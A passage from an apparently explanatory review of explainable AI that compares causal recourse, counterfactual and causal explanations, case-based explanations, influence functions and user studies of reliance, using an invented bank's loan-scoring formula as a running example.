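The lender's sum is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also increases the savings.

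Good advice can also fail because of side effects. If the invented bank advises its applicant to earn €45,000 and she changes jobs to do it, she loses her two years of service and scores only 6. To be approved straight away, she would need a new job that paid €55,000. She could also take the €45,000 job and reapply after two years, which is still a year sooner than if she stayed in her current job at her present pay. She can't work this out from the bank's advice unless she also knows its formula. Karimi and colleagues mention the same example, a better-paid job that changes income and length of employment together, but leave such actions to later work.

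It can be proved that making only the changes in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the feature values it describes only if the changed features have no effect on other features. A test on old German credit data compared the actions requiring the least effort under a causal method with those derived from ordinary counterfactuals, for 50 people whom a model had rejected. The ordinary advice required 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another. It would have had one 32-year-old man wait six years, because the model favoured older borrowers, while the causal method would have had him wait one year and borrow $800 less.

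Those percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Karimi and colleagues measured the effort of each change by its size relative to the feature's range, and got their causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data. The test shows that side effects can alter the advice a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how much effort real applicants would save. Lenders will rarely know the true equations, so a follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), proposes two methods that don't require them. One averages over many possible sets of equations, and the other estimates how an action affects people similar to the applicant. Both still require the lender to know which features affect which.

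### Getting approved and becoming likelier to repay

The invented applicant could pay off her loan with money borrowed from her brother. If the bank doesn't see the family debt, she scores 8 and gets approved, although she owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a change in the decision "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement". Its example is a hospital that turns away visitors whom a model classifies as infected with Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the model's classification but will be just as infectious.

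Karimi and colleagues' method doesn't rule out such advice. It models how features affect one another and the decision, but leaves out the outcome that the decision is supposed to predict. König and colleagues add that outcome, Y, to the causal model, and look for the least costly action a that satisfies:

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), the person's present file) ≥ the chosen level, such as 95%

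Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying the loan. Actions that affect only symptoms of this outcome cannot make it more likely, so the method recommends only actions on its causes.

König and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated settings, with ten runs of 200 people each. In the three settings where people could game the model, ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' method almost never led to improvement. In one setting, a model predicted applicants' skill for a programming job partly from their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both methods recommended only that applicants work on their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more code changes. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes far more effort.

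The harder advice also lasted longer. When König and colleagues replaced the model with others that were about as accurate, people who had followed acceptance advice were unlikely to be accepted, while those who had followed improvement advice did almost as well as before. This bears on the proposal that lenders should have to honour a counterfactual even after they retrain their models. A lender that promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anything is committing itself to wrong decisions. Improvement advice is easier to honour, because any accurate model should recognise the improvement. König and colleagues derive a minimum chance of acceptance from the chance of improvement, γ, and the model's threshold, t:

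chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) ÷ (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the person has at least a 90% chance of acceptance. This guarantee holds only if the model's predictions for people who have acted are right on average.

The simulations gave the method correct causal knowledge, which a real lender would not have. The interests of lenders and applicants can also conflict. An applicant who needs money this month may reasonably prefer advice that is easy to follow and gets her approved. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model can be justified if the model's task is morally questionable. But the lender is better off with advice that improves the applicant's ability to repay, and so is an applicant who would otherwise take on a loan she can't repay.

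Improvement advice is no use to someone who thinks the decision was wrong. If a model keeps a person out of an event because of their country of origin, they might be advised to get vaccinated and never learn that their origin counted. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trace this problem to the fact that recourse starts from the assumption that a refused loan applicant would not have repaid. It aims to change both the decision and whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid, so only the decision needs to change.

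### How people read "if" and "because"

Counterfactual and causal explanations can have nearly the same content. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether the wording matters, using a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal driving limit. Their 127 participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each. One group also read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read causal versions, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the result. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases without help.

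| | Counterfactual | Causal | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers over both parts | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more accurate than people who read causal explanations. No group scored far above the 50% or so expected from guessing, so none had learned much. The two kinds of explanation differed more in how satisfied people felt than in how well they did on the test. People were clearly more satisfied with the counterfactuals, and trusted the app more after reading them. The comparison was slightly unfair, however, because the counterfactual "3 units instead of 4" reveals roughly where the limit lies, while the causal explanation "because he drank 4 units" doesn't.

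Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the causal and counterfactual explanations more alike by replacing the numbers with words such as "more" and "few". They also added an unfamiliar subject, an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In their first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's answers equally well with either. In the second, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, and their decisions matched the app's more often if they had read counterfactual explanations.

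That overall result varied with the app's verdict. Counterfactuals led to better decisions when the verdict was good news, and causal explanations did when it was bad news. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, as in "he was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach". A loan refusal is also bad news, so a causal explanation may help applicants more than the usual counterfactual. However, the finding comes from one experiment about alcohol and chemicals, in which no participant had been refused anything.

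In two more experiments, with 184 and 186 people, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's answers and explanations. Participants' answers about drivers then agreed with the app only 42% and 43% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. They had seen 16 examples of how the app behaved, but answered from what they already knew about alcohol. A test of understanding on a familiar subject, such as alcohol or loans, therefore partly measures knowledge of the world, and people can do well on it without learning much about the model.

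Explanations of a model can also change what people believe about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants rated nine steps he could take from 0 to 100, including getting an advanced degree, buying an office plant and renting a penthouse. Some learned only that an AI system predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. Others also read a counterfactual for each step, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

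People who read the counterfactuals recommended the steps more strongly than the other participants did. Compared with people who saw only the system's prediction, however, they did not think the features predicted salary any better, so they seem to have drawn a conclusion specifically about causes. The effect was small, and it did not appear for the degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which participants already believed affected salary. A recommendation is also only indirect evidence of belief, since a person might suggest a plant just because it can't hurt.

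Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and told half of them in a note that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations do not show what causes higher salaries. The counterfactuals again raised recommendations among people who had not read the note, but among those who had, recommendations were no higher than among people who saw only the prediction. A lender could add such a note at almost no cost, but would have to word it carefully because a refused applicant also needs to know which changes would affect the bank's decision.

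*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations of unexpected events in automated homes, such as a lamp switching itself on. The 17 participants preferred causal explanations for their simpler language and when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

Access to more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct participants' misreadings in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). The study interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when they wanted something it didn't show, they often made an assumption about how the explanation worked and answered anyway.

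Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation doesn't support a conclusion, explains why, and provides an explanation that does. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Such a chatbot could tell the invented bank's applicant that the 0 beside her loan only means she has as many loans as the average applicant, and show her that paying off the loan would get her approved.

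## Explanations by similar cases

A bank can also explain a refusal by showing how it decided earlier applicants' cases. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparables XAI* that people without technical training tend to prefer examples to weights, charts and logical rules. But the bank has to choose which earlier cases count as similar, and an applicant can draw different conclusions depending on which ones she sees.

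### The nearest past applicant

The simplest method, nearest neighbours, measures the distance between the applicant's file and every past file, then shows her the closest few. The applicant at the invented bank earns €30,000, has one open loan and has spent two years in her job. Suppose three past applicants resemble her, but Ana had spent a year longer in her job than she had, Ben earned €5,000 more, and Cleo had no loan.

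| | Income | Open loans | Years in job | Score | Decision | Distance at the first bank | Distance at the second bank | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €30,000 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Refusal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben | €35,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Refusal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cleo | €30,000 | 0 | 2 | 8 | Approval | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both banks use the same scoring formula, but each scales its distances by how much its own applicants vary, as in the search for counterfactuals.

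At the first bank, Ana is the nearest case, so the applicant learns that a third year in her job would not have been enough. At the second bank, Ben is the nearest, so she learns that another €5,000 would not have been enough. In either case, she might wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't count, although each change is worth a point. Only Cleo's file would show her that clearing the loan brings approval, and Cleo is the furthest from her at both banks.

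Another common way to put features on one scale is to divide each difference by the gap between that feature's highest and lowest recorded values. If incomes span €100,000, time in the job 40 years and open loans ten, Cleo is again the furthest, at 0.1. If a clerk then records 50 loans in an unrelated file by mistake, Cleo's distance falls to 0.02. She is now nearer than Ana (0.025) and Ben (0.05), so the applicant sees Cleo's approval instead of a refusal.

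A nearest-neighbour model given these three files would refuse the applicant by two votes to one, and the files would be the actual reason for the refusal. The hypothetical bank's model adds up points and doesn't use past files when it scores someone, so the similar files only illustrate its decision.

Twin systems are meant to narrow this gap. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes how they measure distance using the weights a neural network gives to features, so that cases count as close if the network treats them alike. For the invented bank, the equivalent is the difference in score, which puts Ana and Ben level and Cleo three points away. This distance reflects the model best, but the one file that would help the applicant get a loan still ranks last.

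### Prototypes and borderline cases

A prototype is a typical example of a class, such as refused applicants or a species of bird. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a neural network that classifies images by comparing them with prototypes it has learned. It works in four steps:

1. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes for each class. Each is a list of numbers that encodes a typical part, such as a head or a wing.
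2. The program matches each prototype to the most similar patch of a training image, so that people can see it.
3. For a new image, the network measures how close each prototype comes to any part of the image, and turns the distance into a similarity score.
4. It adds up the weighted scores for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, which the network assigns to that species because the bird's head and wing bars look like the prototypical ones. This resemblance is part of the model's reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found that the network was about as accurate as a comparable one without prototypes.

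The prototypes can still be poor explanations. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, observe that prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts. The network also compares encoded patches, so a person who sees that it matched two wings may not know whether their color, shape or texture mattered. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation of each prototype.

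A typical case may also be far from the one that needs explaining. The invented bank's typical refused applicant might have €25,000, two loans and one year in the job (0 points), which is little help to someone with 5 points who needs 8. A borderline case, such as a refused applicant with €40,000, one loan and two years in the job (7 points), shows her that even €10,000 more would have left her short. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) cites 2004 work by Doyle and colleagues, who found that cases near the boundary between two classes are often more informative than those nearest to the case being explained.

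### The training examples behind a score

Nearest neighbours and prototypes show which cases are like the applicant's, but a developer or auditor may also want to know which past cases most influenced the model. Suppose a simple model estimates the chance of repayment from four past borrowers. Three of them repaid, so its estimate is 75%. Removing the borrower who defaulted would raise the estimate to 100%, while removing one who repaid would lower it to 67%, so the defaulter has the most influence.

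Retraining a large model once for every past case would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect with a formula from statistics:

influence of training example z on the case being explained = −∇L(case)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example. The term ∇L(z) represents how z would shift the model's internal weights, and H, computed from all the training data, represents how strongly the other examples limit that shift. The term ∇L(case) converts the shift in the weights into a change in the error on the case being explained. With n training examples, removing z changes that error by about −1/n times the influence.

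Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple model that recognised handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misread digit and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimates closely matched the real changes.

The influential images were not always similar to the image being classified. In a model that distinguished 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because the model treated the two as very different. Cases that the model fits badly also tend to have more influence. The past borrower whose record did most to lower the invented applicant's score might therefore be a high earner with six loans who defaulted. An auditor looking for errors in the training data would want to see that record, but it would confuse the applicant.

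*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes the estimates as comparatively inaccurate for models with very many internal weights, and proposes a correction. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three versions of the method on small language models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence on each test question that only the first model got right.

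The share of the ten influential sentences that came from the held-back sentences reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for ones such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time. Most of the other influential sentences on grammar were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts, one version mostly picked sentences that mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. An auditor could use such a list as leads, but not as proof of where an output came from.

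### Comparables with adjustments

Property valuers have long estimated the price of a house by comparing it with similar houses that sold recently, called comparables. They adjust each comparable's price for its differences from the house they are valuing. Zhang and colleagues apply this method to machine learning models.

At the first invented bank, the three past applicants all scored higher than the refused applicant. Weighting their scores by similarity, defined as 1 ÷ (1 + distance), gives an average of about 6.5, but her real score is 5. Adjusting each past applicant's file to match hers removes the error. Ana's 6 drops by one point for the extra year, Ben's 6 by one point for the extra €5,000, and Cleo's 8 by three points for the missing loan. All three scores become 5, and the adjustments show how many points each feature is worth.

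Fixed rates like these work because the bank's formula only adds up points. They would mislead at a bank whose model rewards a third year in the job and penalises a sixth. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a program find a path from the comparable to the case in small steps, following the model's own predictions. The program looks for the path that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × gap from the model's predictions + λ₂ × amount of change between steps + λ₃ × most times any one feature changes + λ₄ × reversals of direction + λ₅ × unevenness of the steps

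The last four parts make the path easier to read, and giving them more weight makes it less faithful. In one of the paper's examples, the program values a house of 910 square feet from a larger one that sold for $600,000:

1. Reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet takes off $76,800.
2. Raising the condition rating from 3 to 4 adds $2,800.
3. Moving the house from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown adds $44,800.

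This leaves about $570,700. The last step values 80 metres at nearly $45,000, which would make most valuers suspicious, and a single predicted price would have hidden it. A second comparable comes to $662,300 after adjustments, and the weighted average of the two is $620,200. The model's prediction for this house, however, was $504,600. The adjustments come from the model but the starting prices come from real sales, so the average estimates what the house is worth and does not reproduce the model's output.

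The main experiment had 330 online participants, who estimated house prices or developers' salaries. Each saw between one and four comparables per case, which were either unadjusted, summarised by a weighted sum, adjusted at fixed rates, or adjusted step by step. Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Those who saw step-by-step adjustments made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other groups, while fixed-rate adjustments were no better than unadjusted comparables. Accuracy improved from one comparable to two and got worse with a fourth.

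Participants rated all the forms as similarly easy to use. In earlier sessions with 25 students, several found the step-by-step table overwhelming, and one said he felt too lazy to open it after a few cases. The task was to estimate real prices and salaries, so the experiment shows that the method can help staff who use a model to make decisions. It did not test how well participants understood the model.

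Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked changing one attribute at a time because it matched their own practice. One warned that the houses along the path don't exist and have no market price, so relying on them could add uncertainty.

### When examples hide or reveal a mistake

Loan officers and other staff need explanations that help them notice when the model is wrong, but similar cases can have the opposite effect. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, showed people handwritten digits and a neural network's reading of each. Some participants also saw the three most similar training images, which a twin system had selected. They still recognised the network's mistakes, but judged them less wrong than people without examples did. The examples did not change how people judged correct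 readings.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) also found, in two experiments with 349 people, that examples made single mistakes look more reasonable. People still trusted the network less once its error rate rose above 4%.

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits themselves. Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers both familiar digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script, with three similar images for each. With Kannada, participants took longer and were worse at telling the network's correct readings from its mistakes. Someone who can't tell which differences matter has trouble using a similar case.

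Feature-guided neighbour selection, which Ford and Keane introduced in 2025, changes which examples people see. The nearest neighbours of a misread digit tend to be odd-looking examples of the digit the network took it for, so the mistake looks plausible. The newer method shows typical examples instead. It uses LIME to find the patches of each training image that affected the network's reading, and keeps those that matter across the whole class. It then builds a prototype P from the median value of each pixel, and ranks each training image N in the predicted class by:

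sum over the important patches of (difference between N and P within the patch)²

The three images with the lowest totals become the explanation. The formula compares candidates with the prototype rather than with the digit being explained, so a digit that the network has misread will probably look out of place beside these images.

Ford and Keane tested this with 98 people and 36 Kannada digits, half of them misread. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw the typical examples.

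| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| How correct misread digits seemed (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| How correct rightly read digits seemed (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgments of the network's readings | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The gains were modest but consistent, and people did not become more suspicious of correct readings. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, trust or how helpful they found the examples.

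A group of experiments on mushroom picking had more realistic stakes. Participants saw photographs of mushrooms that have edible or poisonous lookalikes, along with a fictional phone app's guess at the species, and decided whether to pick them. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, by Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, reports an online experiment with 410 people. Some also saw a similar photograph for each species the app suggested, and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the network's guess. They made more correct decisions than people who saw the guesses without these explanations. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that the researchers repeated the result with 328 visitors to an art festival. Most of the visitors who saw the explanations said they had looked mainly at the similar photographs.

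*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* divided 501 people among four versions of a mushroom app. Three explained the app's guesses, using similar photographs, heat maps, or labelled features such as parts of the mushroom, and the fourth gave no explanation. The photographs improved decisions the most. Explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong guess or trust a right one. Whether the photographs do this depends on which ones the method retrieves.

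A loan applicant can't judge by eye how similar two rows of figures are, as a mushroom hunter can with two photographs, because she probably doesn't know how much a year in a job matters to a lender. She is more like the participants who couldn't read Kannada. If the bank refused her wrongly, it may also have refused similar applicants because of the same flaw in its model, which would make a systematic error look like consistent treatment.

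### What a similar case can prove

An applicant who sees Ana's file could object that it isn't why the bank refused her. Unless the model decides by comparing cases, a similar case is only evidence of how the model behaves, though it can be strong evidence. Ana's file matched the applicant's, except that Ana had been in her job a year longer. If more time in the job never lowers a score, a model that refused Ana must also refuse the applicant. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument. It doesn't work with a weaker file, because refusing someone who earned €20,000 doesn't show that the model would refuse someone who earns €30,000. It also fails if the model sometimes gives a stronger file a lower score.

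Ana's file justifies the refusal and Cleo's shows how to avoid it, but neither does both. A bank would serve the applicant better by showing these two files than by showing those of the two nearest neighbours, Ana and Ben.

Such explanations are appealing because they resemble legal precedent, but a court that relies on a precedent usually states which facts in it mattered, and the other side can look for cases that went the other way. An old loan file contains no reasoning, and the applicant cannot search the bank's records. The bank could pick a refused application that resembles hers from thousands of files and leave out an approved one that is more similar. People in some experiments have also judged case-based explanations less fair than other kinds. The bank could answer part of the objection by deciding in advance how to measure similarity and always showing the most similar approval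 along with the most similar refusal. An auditor with access to all the files could check that it had done so.

Showing real files also exposes other people's data. In a small town, an income, a number of loans and a length of service may be enough to identify someone without a name. Valuers rarely face this problem, because house sales are public record in many places. The bank could instead show the applicant an invented file, which would be equally good evidence about the model, since the bank can run any file through it. But an invented file would not be a precedent, because it could not show that the bank had ever treated a real person that way. An auditor would have to inspect the real files in confidence to check that.

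## Which explanations help people understand a model

A loan officer can find an explanation clear and still wrongly predict the model's decision on the next application. Researchers therefore give people tasks with right and wrong answers. Some tasks measure understanding directly, and others measure whether people plan or decide better with an explanation than without one.

### Three ways to test understanding

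The simplest test of whether someone understands a model is to show them a new file and ask them to predict the model's output. Researchers call this forward simulation and score it by the share of predictions that are correct. If the model approves half the files, random guessing scores about 50%.

In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a file and its output and has to change one feature so that the output flips. This is harder than predicting the output because it means working backwards. A reader can predict the invented bank's refusal just by adding up the applicant's points, but to get her approved through income alone, the reader also has to work out how many points she is below the threshold and how much more income would make up the difference.

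A third test suits staff who decide with a model's help. They need to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measure this by having people answer alone, see the model's advice, and then answer again. They calculate two shares, which Schemmer and colleagues devised:

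right advice accepted = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

wrong advice rejected = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a loan officer is at first wrong on four files that the model gets right, and switches to the model's answer on three of them, or 75%. She is also at first right on five files that the model gets wrong, and keeps her answer on two of them, or 40%. An officer who always copied the model would get 100% and 0%, so the first figure alone could make blind trust look like good judgment, and the second alone could do the same for stubbornness.

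### Predicting what the model will do

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of describing a whole model. Weights are multipliers for each feature, as in the invented bank's formula. Rules form a decision tree, a chain of questions such as "Is income above €35,000?" that ends in an answer. The researchers trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six features each, and described each network with weights or rules. Both descriptions approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of the test cases.

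The 340 online participants each made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to flip the output by changing one feature. They could see the explanation in some rounds and had to remember it in others. A third group saw a mixture of weights and rules. The clearest differences between weights and rules were:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine: predicting the output from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
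| Mushrooms: predicting the output with the explanation in view | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine: flipping the output | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Rules were hard to remember. People predicted 74.8% of wines and 78.7% of mushrooms correctly when they could see the tree, but only 63.9% of each from memory. People given weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them.

Rules also did better on mushrooms than on wine. Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is because the mushroom data contained more relationships that a weighted sum can't capture, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. By the same reasoning, weights would suit the invented bank, which adds up points, and rules would suit a bank that refuses everyone who earns less than €35,000 or has an open loan.

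These figures probably overstate how well people understand both formats, because they leave out another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, who failed a short check on whether they could read the explanations. A bank that puts weights or rules in a refusal letter can't exclude the applicants who misread them.

Predicting a model's house prices is a harder test because the output is an amount rather than one of two labels. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, divided 236 online workers into four groups. One group saw only the model's price for each house. Each of the others also saw either SHAP attributions, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature instead of one value. The counterfactuals described a similar house that the model would price 50,000 lower. After practising on 20 houses,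 participants predicted the model's price for 20 more without help, and no group did significantly better than another.

Everyone, including the group without explanations, saw the model's actual price after each of those 20 predictions. So people may have learned about as much from watching the model as they could have from the explanations. An applicant usually can't learn this way, because she sees only one decision.

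### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Someone who understands what an explanation states may also draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for both with 200 people in Britain and two simple models that predicted the risk of disease. Each participant saw four explanations:

- the model's full structure
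- a list of how much each feature counts overall
- a counterfactual
- a decision surface, which is a map of the model's outputs as two features vary and the rest stay fixed.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. On that statement, 85% were correct with the decision surface, 68% with the list, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full structure.

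They did much worse on the statements that the explanations gave too little information to judge. Only 39% recognised this for the counterfactual, and significantly fewer did for each of the other explanations. A typical mistake was to conclude from a map of body mass index and glucose that these were the two most influential features, although the map contained no information about the others. A similar map for the invented bank's applicant could plot income against years in the job. It would show her which combinations lead to approval while she has one loan, but she might never learn that clearing the loan would be enough.

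People who misread the feature list or the model's structure in this way were also more confident than those who recognised the limits. An easy-to-follow explanation can therefore leave people more confident in a false belief.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-read, but the evidence is mixed. Participants over-read the two easiest explanations more than the counterfactual, yet they over-read the full structure, which they found difficult, about as much as the two easiest. Those who understood more of the stated content were no better or worse at recognising what was missing. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was correct for four. The task may have exaggerated the problem, because people taking a survey tend to assume that its questions have answers.

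### Planning a better application

Refused applicants mainly need to know what to do next, and researchers usually assume that counterfactuals are the best way to tell them. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, using three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants played career advisers to students an employer had rejected for internships. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills, and a simple weighted model decided who got an internship. Advisers could pick up to four courses over three semesters, and each course was worth one star.

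The advisers had to get the student accepted as quickly as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. The model had no information about this urgency or about when the college offered each course. In some tasks, following a counterfactual explanation exactly took three semesters because of the timetable, although another plan would have worked in two.

Each experiment compared one kind of explanation with a ranked list of the three most important skills, much like the principal reasons in an American credit refusal. The list gave no numbers. In the table, the result for the list comes second.

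| Explanation compared with the list | Students accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable clashed |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.90 vs 2.47 |
| Feature attributions | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.62 vs 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.95 vs 2.36 |

With a single counterfactual, advisers got no more students accepted than with the list, and they made slower plans when the timetable clashed. Most simply followed the counterfactual, whereas with the list they more often skipped a skill whose courses came too late and made up for it with the next skill. Yet about three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the other explanation to the list, mostly because it was more specific or easier to take in.

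Upadhyay and colleagues designed the clash so that anyone who followed the counterfactual would lose time. Their experiments therefore show that a counterfactual can delay people, but not how often it would delay real applicants. The counterfactual led to slightly faster plans than the list when the timetable suited it. The semester figures also exclude plans that failed, and with two counterfactuals the share of students accepted was 16 percentage points higher, which may matter more than a few months.

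The invented bank could send its applicant both kinds of explanation. She would learn from a counterfactual that three more years in the job would be enough, and from a ranked list that her loan matters too, which would be useful if she could pay it off next month. The experiments did not test the two kinds together.

### Deciding with the model's help

Staff need explanations that improve their decisions about the world, which is a different goal from predicting what the model will do. In the first part of the house-price experiment, participants saw 20 houses with the model's price and estimated what each was really worth. Only people given interval counterfactuals did significantly better than people given no explanation. Single counterfactuals and SHAP attributions also seemed to help a little, but those differences could have been due to chance.

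Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior to the other explanations, although they found no significant difference when they compared the three kinds with one another. Their result is good evidence that intervals help, but the evidence that they help more than the other explanations do is weak. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues found a much larger advantage for ranges over single points, but they asked people about the model's decisions, not about the world.

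In the last part, participants chose whether to price each of 30 houses themselves or let the model do it. People who had seen intervals let the model price more houses than people who had seen no explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then relied on the model most of the time. Relying on the model was usually sensible, since it tended to make smaller errors than the participants. But the model's quality never varied, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would help people notice a bad model.

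In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) included some wrong predictions from a model when they asked 288 people to accept or reject loan requests. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: three similar cases, SHAP attributions, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. After eight practice requests with feedback, participants judged eight more for a small bonus per correct answer. The researchers told participants that the model was 83% accurate but deliberately picked requests on which it was right only five times out of eight.

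The researchers had expected attributions to produce the most correct decisions, but found no significant differences between the groups. In later, unplanned analyses, people with counterfactuals followed the model more often when it was right and found those requests easier. They also rated counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions. Many unplanned comparisons will produce some differences by chance, so the benefit of counterfactuals needs a new test.

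The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with the model, and they tended to follow confident predictions even when the model was wrong.

Casolin and colleagues measured reliance more precisely. They asked 274 participants to identify birds in 12 photographs with help from a model that was right on seven of them. The model's advice appeared alone, with important pixels highlighted, with two similar training images, or with both kinds of explanation.

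| | Advice alone | Highlighting | Similar images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Correct final answers | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

No explanation significantly improved reliance or accuracy compared with advice alone. People who saw similar images accepted correct advice more often than people who saw highlighting, but were worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

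In a second task, participants used the explanations to work out what the model had predicted for four new photographs. When the model was wrong and the examples were good, people with similar images did about 34 percentage points better than people with highlighting. They understood the model's output better but had not become better at judging whether it was right. A viewer who sees two photographs of sparrows can infer that the model predicted a sparrow, but the bird may still be a wren. Similar photographs did improve decisions in the mushroom experiments, where the app showed one for each species it suggested, so people could compare the possible answers.

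### How much an explanation could add

When an explanation makes no difference in an experiment, the explanation may be bad, or there may have been nothing for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking the second possibility before recruiting anyone. Their method calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do with all the available information, and how well the same decision-maker would do without it:

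R(file) = average, over all files, of the expected payoff of the best decision for that file

R(none) = expected payoff of the best single decision for everyone

most that an explanation could add = R(file) − R(none)

Suppose the invented bank earns €1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses €3,000 on a default. Lending is profitable on average if the chance of repayment is above 75%. Half the applicants have files that indicate a 95% chance, and the other half's files indicate 65%.

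1. Without looking at the files, the best policy is to lend to everyone. On average, 80% repay, so the bank makes 800 − 600 = €200 per applicant.
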